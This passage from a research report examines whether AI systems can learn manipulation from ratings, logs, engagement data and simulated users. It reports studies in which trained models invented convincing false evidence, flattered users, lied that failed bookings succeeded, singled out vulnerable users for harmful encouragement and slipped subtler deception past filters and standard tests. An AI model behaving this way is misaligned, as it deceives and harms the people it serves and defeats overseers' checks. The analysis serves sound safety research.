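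After RLHF, people approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were barely more correct. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
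| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained, readers on the reading task accepted more than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so they hadn't become lazier.

The models had learned to deceive more effectively, though nobody had asked for this. Before RLHF, the question-answering model already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes switched partway from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the tests people thought to write. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled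 people far less often.

This is the best evidence against the bottleneck claim in the research on ratings, because the models learned to deceive without live human feedback. The two reward models came from stored judgements of other systems' answers. The programming reward used automatic tests instead of ratings, and the researchers chose those tests after watching how people check code. Its correlation with a person's verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people, and it was enough to train a skill that then worked on real people.

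It is a narrow skill, though. The readers had no prior opinion about the passage, and a wrong judgement cost them $1.50. They saw each argument once and couldn't question the model, whereas the victim of a long fraud can ask questions, take time to think and talk to a relative. Misleading someone for three minutes about a text they have just skimmed is probably part of a fraudster's work, but not most of it.

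The models were also small and are now old. A stronger model might win approval more often by answering correctly, in which case the same reward would teach it less deception. But on questions too hard for the model, the easiest way to win approval would still be to give an answer that looks right.

### How much of today's sycophancy comes from ratings

If ratings were teaching models to manipulate people, sycophancy should appear, or at least increase sharply, when preference training begins. Several studies in 2026 checked this with open models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. The developers of the strongest models don't publish these copies, so the evidence comes mostly from fairly small models.

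In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three such models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The finished models were very sycophantic. They sided with the user's stated opinion 92 to 94% of the time, where 50% would be neutral, and under repeated pushback they abandoned between 43 and 68% of their correct answers to maths and medical questions. But most of this sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers, before preference training began. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one model, the largest increase on the opinion test (11.7 points) came from a later stage that rewards answers a computer can check, without human approval.

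Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked 30 open models from 10 families across 741 saved versions. They also found that most of the models deferred to users before post-training began, and that post-training then raised or lowered this tendency modestly. In one model, it jumped when the developers added examples of instructions and replies to the training text.

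Yao and colleagues found that whether sycophancy comes from post-training depends on the kind of sycophancy. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a claim that a particular answer was right. Even the models with no post-training deferred to these claims, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user just objected to their answer, those models mostly kept it, while every post-trained version changed its answer more often. So models seem to learn from pretraining text to defer to credible sources, and post-training seems to make them more likely to back down when a user objects.

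The clearest result in the other direction comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). During preference training, the share of correct answers that OLMo 3 7B dropped under pushback rose from 12% to 32%. Yang and colleagues also tested this model and saw a rise of only 3 points at the same stage, from a much higher starting level, but they used different questions and more persistent pushback.

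However, human raters did not cause that increase. For half of the training pairs, the developers had simply labelled a large model's answer as better and a small model's as worse, and an AI judge had helped choose the better answer in nearly all the rest. The large model was 22.5 times more sycophantic than the small one, and the student learned this sycophancy from answers that looked ordinary. When Blank and colleagues trained the student only on the pairs labelled by model size, it abandoned 35% of its correct answers. When they swapped the labels, it abandoned 0.6%.

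A model's sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that human ratings have trained it to influence people. It may have picked up the habit from example answers or from another model. Yang and colleagues point out that human preferences could still be the original source, because many of the example answers were written by stronger models that had already been through preference training. Even then, the model trained on those answers would have copied the habit without practising on people.

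### Pleasing someone and persuading them

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies about a personal conflict made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks as they discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. Compared with the neutral group, those with the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) and closer to preferring the AI's advice over that of friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people. In a separate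 study, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI unlabeled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt understood.

By this report's definitions, some of that is persuasion, and flattery that leaves someone less willing to apologise may well count as manipulation. But the AI moved people further in a direction they were already leaning, and nobody had chosen the outcome in advance. A fraudster or propagandist wants a particular outcome, often one the target would resist. The sycophancy in Ibrahim and colleagues' studies also came from written instructions. If a paragraph of instructions can produce the behaviour, a model hardly needs practice on people to learn it, so these harms are poor evidence for or against a bottleneck.

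A study of spoken conversations separates pleasing from persuading more directly. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 British adults whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views without an AI. Depending on the group, the model was assigned the position that feminism had not gone far enough, the position that it had gone too far, or no position. The researchers told the model to maintain any assigned position if tenable, but did not tell it to persuade anyone.

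Relative to the control group, the version arguing "not far enough" shifted people's opinions by 0.96 points in that direction, and the version arguing "too far" shifted them by 0.38 points the other way. With no assigned position, GPT-4o shifted them by 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The researchers used another model to label each conversation as sycophantic or not. They counted an AI as sycophantic if it protected the user's self-image and avoided any real challenge, even if it nominally disagreed. Between 87 and 98% of conversations were sycophantic, depending on the group. People in these conversations enjoyed them more, felt the AI was more on their side and rated it as more persuasive, but their opinions did not move measurably more than other people's.

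That null result is fairly weak. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy, and the margin of error is about half a point either way, which is larger than the whole effect of arguing "too far". The analysis also appears to use people's final positions on the scale, so if flattery had helped the AI argue both sides, the two effects would have partly cancelled. The researchers didn't assign sycophancy at random, so the sycophantic conversations may have differed from the others in other ways.

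The finding about perceived persuasiveness is more useful for the bottleneck question. People rated the AI as about equally persuasive whichever side it took, although their views changed more than twice as much when it argued one side than when it argued the other. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward pleasant conversations and could miss the ones that changed people's views. Training an AI to persuade better requires measuring what people believe before and after the conversation, which ordinary preference ratings don't do.

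### What a rating can and cannot reward

The argument that ordinary ratings already select for persuasion is still strong where raters can't check an answer. Companies collect these ratings in bulk, from real people and on nearly every subject. Wen and colleagues showed that the persuasive skill models learn this way also works on people whose ratings weren't used in training. As models take on work that fewer people can check, more ratings will depend on how convincing an answer looks.

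This argument is good but limited, because the ratings nearly always reward a model for convincing someone that one answer is better than another. Most raters judge only one reply or a pair of replies. They risk nothing by being wrong, and nobody asks them a week later what they did with the advice. A model can't learn from such ratings how to win back someone who has become suspicious, or when to ask for money.

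Training on approval can even make a model worse at manipulation. To move someone against their view, a persuader has to keep disagreeing for a while, and people often dislike that. If raters mark it down, training will teach the model to give in, as the post-trained models in Yao and colleagues' tests did when a user merely objected. A model that drops a correct answer because someone questions it would be bad at manipulating people. It might still do harm by encouraging a user's bad idea, but it would be following the user's view rather than changing it.

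Ratings can therefore replace live practice for teaching a model to make wrong answers pass a quick check, so slow feedback from real people doesn't bottleneck that skill. The case that ratings can also replace live practice for changing a resistant person's mind is much weaker, and no experiment here tests it directly. One could test it by having versions of a model from before and after training on human ratings argue against people's existing views, then comparing how far opinions moved. The open models that Yang and colleagues used are available in both versions, but at least two of the three learned from preferences supplied by AI systems, and a proper test would need a model trained on people's choices.

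## Checking what logged conversations and usage data can teach

A rating records what someone thought of one answer. The logs of a popular chatbot or advertising platform also record what people did next, such as whether they objected, clicked a link, kept talking or came back the following week. Companies collect these reactions from real people without recruiting anyone. If an AI can learn manipulation well from logs, the bottleneck claim fails for companies with large logs, though it could still hold for everyone else.

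### What a stored conversation reveals

Ordinary records mix up the effect of a tactic with the kind of person it was used on, as with the salespeople who spoke boldly to customers who were already going to buy. A chatbot's log has less of this problem because it can store all the text the language model responds to, whereas a salesperson reacts to a customer's face and leaves no record of it. The model also picks its words partly at random, so two people who type the same message can get different replies by chance, and a large log therefore contains many small accidental experiments.

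But the people in those experiments chose to use a chatbot because they wanted something from it, and what works on them may not work on a stranger who never asked to talk. Users who leave a reaction are an even more selected group. In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic-led study of Claude.ai conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) warn that rated conversations differ from ordinary traffic and may over-represent problematic ones.

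Most users also don't say what they thought. *WildReward* (2026) examined the user's next message in 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% of these messages expressed no feedback and 17% were negative, which leaves about 1% for praise. Even users who give praise rarely say what they believe. A user who stops typing may be convinced, bored or interrupted.

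A log also covers only the tactics that the old chatbot used, so a developer has to infer how a new version would perform from the old version's conversations.

### Estimating a new version from old conversations

The standard method is importance weighting, which gives a logged conversation more weight if the new version would have been more likely to produce it:

estimated success of the new version = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ rᵢ

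wᵢ = π_new(replyᵢ) / π_old(replyᵢ)

n is the number of logged conversations, and Σ sums over them. rᵢ is the outcome of conversation i, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the new and old versions would give the logged reply in that situation.

Suppose a chatbot cites evidence in 800 conversations and succeeds in 80 of them, and tells a story in another 200 and succeeds in 40. Its overall success rate is 12%. Without anyone talking to a new version, we can use these logs to estimate how often it would succeed if it used each approach half the time. We weight each success by the new version's rate of using that approach divided by the old version's rate, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for evidence and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for stories. The estimated success rate is (0.625 × 80 + 2.5 × 40) / 1,000, or 15%.

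This fails when the choice is between whole texts. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight is therefore the product of the ratios for each token. If the new version is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to produce each token, the weight is about 6 after 10 tokens and over 80 million after 100. One conversation with that weight would outweigh the rest of the log.

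Weights that large are rare, because the weights average 1 over everything the old version might write. But when a few weights are huge, nearly all the others are close to zero, so the log holds much less information than its size suggests. A rule of thumb for estimating how much it holds is to divide the number of conversations by the average squared weight. If each token's ratio is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8, the average squared weight is about 50 for a reply of 100 tokens and about 129,000 for a reply of 300 tokens, which is a few paragraphs. A million logged replies of 300 tokens would then give about as much information as eight replies from the new version.

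A developer can avoid this by comparing strategies instead of exact words. If the old chatbot used eight strategies equally often, no weight can exceed 8, but the developer can then learn from the log only which of the eight to use. The developer can also change the model in small steps, which keeps the ratios near 1, but each step requires new conversations with real people.

Meta and Baidu, among others, have instead trained a reward model on the log and used it to score new text. This avoids the enormous weights, but the reward model has to extrapolate to text unlike anything in the log, and training pushes the language model towards text that the reward model scores too highly.

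### Learning from clicks

The clearest example of a model learning to influence people from stored reactions comes from advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisers' text. Facebook advertisers had already tested several human-written versions of the same advertisement for the same target audience. The researchers collected about 7 million pairs of versions that differed only in their main text, and trained a reward model to predict which of the two had the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views). They then used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write text that the reward model scored highly.

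On new pairs, the reward model picked the better text only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the clicks is probably part of the reason. Versions needed at least 2,000 views to qualify. With that many views each and a click-through rate of about 3%, a version whose true rate is 0.2 percentage points higher would come out ahead only about 64% of the time. When training went on too long, the reward model's scores kept rising while the generated text became repetitive or irrelevant, so the researchers had to pick an earlier copy of the text-writing model.

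Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers, who created about 640,000 ad versions. Meta randomly assigned each advertiser to receive suggestions from either AdLlama or a similar model trained only to imitate curated ads. The AdLlama group's click-through rate was 6.7% higher, a rise from about 3.1% of views to 3.3%. If the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for the increase. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions, a sign that they liked its suggestions.

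This is good evidence that stored reactions can teach a model something that works on real people. AdLlama learned in a single round from ads that humans had written, and never from the results of its own ads. But it only had to get more clicks than another small AI model. A click shows only that the text interested someone enough to look, not that they believed the claim or bought the product, and a misleading ad can get a click as easily as an honest one. Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, which they found too rare and noisy to train on. AdLlama therefore provides evidence about a brief kind of persuasion, but little about manipulation.

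Baidu has since trained a model to write advertisements using a reward that included predicted conversions (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *RELATE*). A conversion means that the viewer clicks and then does what the advertiser wanted, such as buying something. After deployment, the conversion rate rose by 9.19% relative to Baidu's previous system. So a large platform can learn from an act that is rarer than a click and takes more effort. The reward also penalised exaggerated or misleading claims, so we can't tell from this result how much such claims would have helped.

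### Learning from marked changes of mind

Clicks and purchases don't show whether someone changed their mind. Reddit's ChangeMyView forum gives more direct evidence, because its users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. *I understand your perspective* (2026) analyses a public collection of 20,626 posts and 1,260,266 comments from the forum, all written before 2016 and therefore by humans. Because many comments answer the same post, a developer could compare one that earned a delta with one that didn't, much as Meta compared two versions of an advertisement.

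*Change My View?* (2026) notes that a delta may mean the poster abandoned their opinion, qualified it or just conceded a good point. Only the original poster's delta counts, and it is either given or not, so the record almost certainly misses smaller shifts. The study cuts discussions off partway through and tests whether a forecaster can predict if a delta will follow. A reward model does the same job, but a model that can recognise a winning argument can't necessarily write one.

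These posters have also said publicly that they are open to changing their minds, unlike the target of a fraud. A model trained on deltas would mostly practise arguing with people who want an argument. It might still learn to invent evidence, since a poster who doesn't check a false statistic may award a delta for it. It would get no practice at isolating someone from their friends or exploiting their loneliness.

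Stored persuasive writing can also help a model learn to persuade, even without any record of who changed their mind. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a model trained on persuasive texts produced 73% more attitude change than one trained only on conspiracy material. Further training on preferences between texts added nothing measurable, perhaps because the model had already learned most of what it could from the data. The conspiracy model is a strange baseline, though, and imitating the most successful conversations in the Levers study produced almost no gain.

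### Learning from what users say

Chatbot users mostly give feedback when they retry a request. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the messages in WildChat. They found that users retried a request with some feedback in 26.51% of messages and gave praise in 1.25%. After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages were retries with feedback.

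The researchers used this log in two ways. In one, a small Llama model rewrote an unsatisfactory answer to address the user's complaint, then learned to prefer the rewrite. In the other, they summarised each user's preferences from past conversations, and a reward model used the summary to choose between new answers. Both methods made the model better at following instructions and at suiting individual users. The first also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but for that result the complaints came from simulated users, because the researchers had no real conversations of that kind.

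This is learning from real people's reactions, but it is almost the reverse of practising persuasion. When a user asks for more detail, the correction moves the model towards the user's goal, whereas a manipulator has to move the user towards someone else's goal. The summaries of individual preferences could help a manipulator do this, although personal information added little in the Levers study.

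The feedback in logs can also be misleading. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused. Training on the content of users' complaints improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when these errors build up. A very small model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp ran this process 127 times, for up to a year each. On a simulated shopping site, training with a judge that knew the true outcome raised the model's score from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week, and the score stayed there.

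The judges that read only the user's reaction did worse. When shoppers politely thanked the model as they gave up, one judge took this as satisfaction. In three of the five runs with that judge, the model learned from one to three such conversations on the first night, and its score fell to 3 or below. With a stricter judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but this judge accepted few lessons, and by day 60 those four runs had dropped to between 9 and 22. In a customer-service test, 80% of the lessons were conversations in which the model had failed but the customer had thanked it. Across 97 of the shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a correlation of −0.81).

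The users were simulated and the models tiny, so these numbers won't carry over to a large chatbot, but the same mistake is easy to imagine in persuasion. People say "good point" to end an argument, so a persuader trained to elicit those words would learn to make people want to leave. A fraudster, by contrast, knows whether the money arrived, so a log of real frauds would include a reliable record of success, which a log of political conversations lacks. Only criminals, and perhaps banks or the police, would have such a log.

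### Learning to keep people talking

Companies do have reliable records of whether people stay in a conversation. Getting someone to keep talking is persuasion in the broad sense, since it changes what they do.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues worked with Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They trained reward models on a log of 50 million partial conversations, then had the chatbot write several replies and send the one with the highest score. The best versions made conversations up to 70% longer. In one test lasting a month, the researchers compared three reward models with a chatbot that didn't use one.

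| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on bringing people back a month later. The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points either way, so the ranking isn't certain. Still, training on requests for a different reply, which arrive within seconds, improved a result that took thirty days to measure. A developer may therefore need slow feedback only occasionally, to find out which quick signal to train on.

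Each tenfold increase in data also added about 11 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, with no sign of levelling off at 24 million examples. More human feedback improved the skill, as the bottleneck claim requires, but the company already had that feedback at almost no extra cost.

Meta ran a similar experiment on its own assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart emoji, then used it to train the assistant. Users left hearts on about 0.1% of messages. The version trained most strongly on this signal received 28% more hearts in a live test, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes when the user wasn't leaving, because people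 tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation.

An engaging chatbot isn't necessarily manipulative, and neither team measured whether the replies bypassed users' judgement. But some of what users reward is worrying. Sharma and McCain's team analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the AI might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Signs of distorted beliefs were the most common, but severe ones appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs of distortion received more thumbs-up than average.

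Some people in the study sent messages the AI had written for them and then said they regretted it. Others took real-world actions because of false beliefs the AI had endorsed, and most of them showed no regret. A developer who rewarded thumbs-up ratings would therefore reward some harmful influence. The study doesn't show that a model would learn to seek out such influence, because these users often asked for it and the study involved no training.

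### How the GPT-4o update got through

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback and memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

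Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automatic tests and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, a randomised comparison with the existing version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the model.

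The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which measure much the same thing as the new reward. A model that has learned to please users will therefore do well on the test.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results looked good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

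### What a billion users could supply

OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time of that update, and it reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. At the later figure, if one user in 10,000 gave a usable signal each week about whether the chatbot changed their mind, OpenAI would collect 120,000 signals a week. That rate is invented, but the result would be more than twice the 56,283 conversations that the Levers reward model learned from. With the noise levels in that study, 120,000 signals would be enough for about 17 separate tests of whether one version is one point more persuasive than another.

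The answer depends heavily on the rate. If one user in a million gave a signal, the company would get 1,200 signals a week and need almost a year to match the Levers data. Hearts and thumbs are much more common, but a usable signal would have to include the person's opinion on a subject before and after the chatbot argued for something on it.

A company could learn its users' opinions by asking them. Chai already asks its users to rate 5% of replies, and a short question about opinions would be no harder to send. Retraining the chatbot on the answers would use live human feedback, with a delay between rounds. A shortage of people is therefore unlikely to limit how well a company of this size could train a chatbot in ordinary persuasion.

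Practising manipulation this way would be riskier for the company, because users and staff might notice. OpenAI spotted the flattery within two days, but flattery is easy to see in a transcript. A chatbot that misled people skilfully would produce fewer complaints, and most of the people in the Claude.ai study who acted on false beliefs didn't complain.

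## Checking what training against simulated users produces

A simulated user can't be harmed or complain publicly, so a developer can let a model practise manipulation on one as often as the computing budget allows. The model in training writes a message, and a second model, playing the user, replies. The second model usually supplies the reward too, by rating the message or by deciding whether to buy, vote or agree. The developer uses the reward to update the first model and repeats the cycle, normally without changing the second model.

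Training against simulated users solves most of the latency and throughput problems, because a simulated user answers in seconds and thousands can answer at once. A developer can even ask for the user's opinion "three months later", although the answer is only a prediction. The feedback is also less noisy, because the model can start the same conversation with the same simulated person several times, whereas a real person would remember the earlier attempts. The model can explore more freely, since an odd remark that ends the conversation wastes nobody's time, but it still learns only from tactics it happens to try.

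Validity remains a problem, and simulation probably makes it worse, since a thumbs-up rating at least comes from a person. If an argument persuades a simulated user but would not persuade real people, training will still reinforce it. There is less reason to trust the simulated reaction when the tactic is more unusual.

### Training on simulated approval

The most detailed study of manipulation in this kind of training is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024). They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all test conversations. Simulated users rated its replies, and the researchers treated the best-rated conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated as if they had received a thumbs-down. After each round of training, simulated users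 rated the updated model in new conversations.

| Setting | What led to high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a flight, hotel, event or restaurant | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as whether to gamble | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
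| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic for every user in the therapy setting to reward harmful encouragement, so they reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to identify those users from notes about their character and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned even faster when the notes mentioned color preferences instead of gullibility, with the vulnerable users liking red and the others liking blue. In another version, nothing distinguished the two groups at the start, so the model had to find out who was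 vulnerable by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the rest.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up to 75% of the data. The second was to have a separate model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to stop lying about bookings and instead steer users away from making them, a subtler deception that the filter often missed.

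Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change, so a developer who relied on them could release such a model without noticing anything wrong. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behaviour in the therapy setting.

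Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was artificial. The booking tool always failed, and the users who took a risk had a good experience afterwards, which they call unrealistic. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it would. They argue that the simulated ratings only need to resemble those of a small minority of real people, since the model can learn to target that minority. They did not test real users, which would have been costly and, in these settings, ethically difficult. They cite Wen and colleagues, whose models learned to pass off wrong answers as right ones, as evidence from real people.

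The model gave only one or two replies in each conversation. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make long manipulation more effective. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that simulated practice can teach a model to run a fraud that takes weeks.

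### Willingness and skill

How often a model manipulates people successfully depends on two things:

successful manipulation per conversation = share of conversations in which it tries × success rate when it tries

How often a model tries to manipulate people depends on its disposition, while how often its attempts succeed depends on its skill. Suppose a safety-trained model tries to manipulate people in 5% of conversations and a fifth of those attempts succeed, so that it succeeds in 1% of all conversations. If training raises the share of conversations with an attempt to 90% and changes nothing else, the model will succeed in 18% of all conversations, eighteen times as many as before, even though it is no better at manipulation.

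Most of what Williams and colleagues found looks like a change in the model's disposition rather than its skill. In the therapy and political settings, the users already held the view or wanted to do the harmful thing, so the model only had to agree, which its safety training had kept it from doing. The speed of the change also suggests this, because the training method explored only by random sampling and so could reinforce only behaviour that the model already produced occasionally, or small steps beyond it.

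The advice setting is closer to a test of skill, because the users were undecided and the trained model got more of them to go ahead. But another language model estimated how likely each user was to go ahead. The trained model got better at raising that estimate, and it may or may not have become more persuasive to real people.

Manipulation skill also includes identifying vulnerable users. The model did learn in training that simulated users who like red are easier to exploit, which it couldn't have known beforehand, but the researchers had built that pattern into the simulation. Real victims show other signs, and a model would have to learn those from data about real people.

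One could separate willingness from skill by telling the original model to manipulate, removing whatever makes it refuse, and comparing how well it and the trained model manipulate new people. If the two did equally well, training would have changed only the model's willingness. Williams and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

The bottleneck claim is about skill, so these results do little to refute it. They are more relevant to accidental harm, because a company that trains on users' approval could unintentionally produce a manipulative model. A fraudster has less need of such training, since a model will often be willing to manipulate people if asked.

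### Competing for simulated customers and voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, or social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated people, each with a short biography, chose between two versions of each text. One method trained the model to imitate the versions that most of the audience preferred. Another also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

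According to the study's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

These gains are percentage points above an even split, so the 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of choices against its earlier version. The increases in bad behaviour are relative, and most start from a low base:

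| Behaviour | Share of texts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% | 30.01% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% |

"Disinformation" here means any figure that wasn't in the source, as when a post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Such errors matter, but a model can make them through carelessness as well as by trying to mislead.

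The summary also combines results from different models. The Llama version that produced the 6.3% gain had 5.7% more misrepresentation, while the version with 14.0% more misrepresentation gained slightly less, at 5.9 points. In the election task, the gain in votes comes from Llama, and the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training. A second simulated audience was described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With that audience, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not.

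El and Zou also tested one of the sales models on people. They showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written by the model before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% rate with simulated customers. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.00016), but that calculation treats every choice as independent. Because the choices came from so few people and covered so few products, the real uncertainty is larger.

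This is direct evidence that practice on simulated people can improve persuasion of real ones, at least in a single paragraph of advertising. It is not evidence that the model learned to deceive them. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, so we would expect about one among the 49. Even if every misleading pitch had beaten its rival, rather than the half expected by chance, that would explain at most 1.3 of the 5.9 points gained in simulation, so most of the improvement must have come from something else.

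A developer of advertising text has little need for simulated users, because hiring real people would be cheap. The simulated customers made about 20,000 choices during training. If a real person took half a minute over each, the wages would come to about $2,000 at the $12 an hour that El and Zou paid their participants. Real customers would disagree more, though, which would make the signal noisier.

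### Practising whole conversations

Simulation is more useful when persuasion takes several turns, because the developer can see which message changed the outcome. Several studies have trained models this way, but none of the three below tested whether the trained model could persuade real people.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) drew on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about how a sender influences a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to change the opinion of a larger Llama model, which rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7. Over three rounds of argument, the small model moved the listener's rating by 0.21 points before training and 0.38 points after. It also improved against two listeners it hadn't trained with, from 1.34 to 1.67 points with a Mistral model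 and from 0.80 to 0.86 with a Qwen model.

So the small model learned something that wasn't specific to one listener, but general ability mattered more here than practice. The trained model was still far behind the frontier models of early 2025, which had no such training. Against the same Llama listener, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.27 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.04. An ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.42, which was also slightly better than the trained model.

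The choice of listener mattered even more, since the same untrained model moved the Mistral listener more than six times as far as the Llama listener. A developer therefore can't tell from these scores how far the model would move a person. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to judge whether a simulated listener's changes of opinion looked reasonable. Their study is also about selective disclosure without deception, so it concerns persuasion far more than manipulation.

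*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) trained a system to ask for charity donations from a language model playing a potential donor. At each turn, the system estimated the donor's personality from their latest message, chose one of 27 strategies, and usually replied with a sentence taken from real fundraising conversations. Other models, trained on 1,017 real conversations, predicted whether the donor would agree, how much they would give and whether they would change their mind. These predictions were used as the reward.

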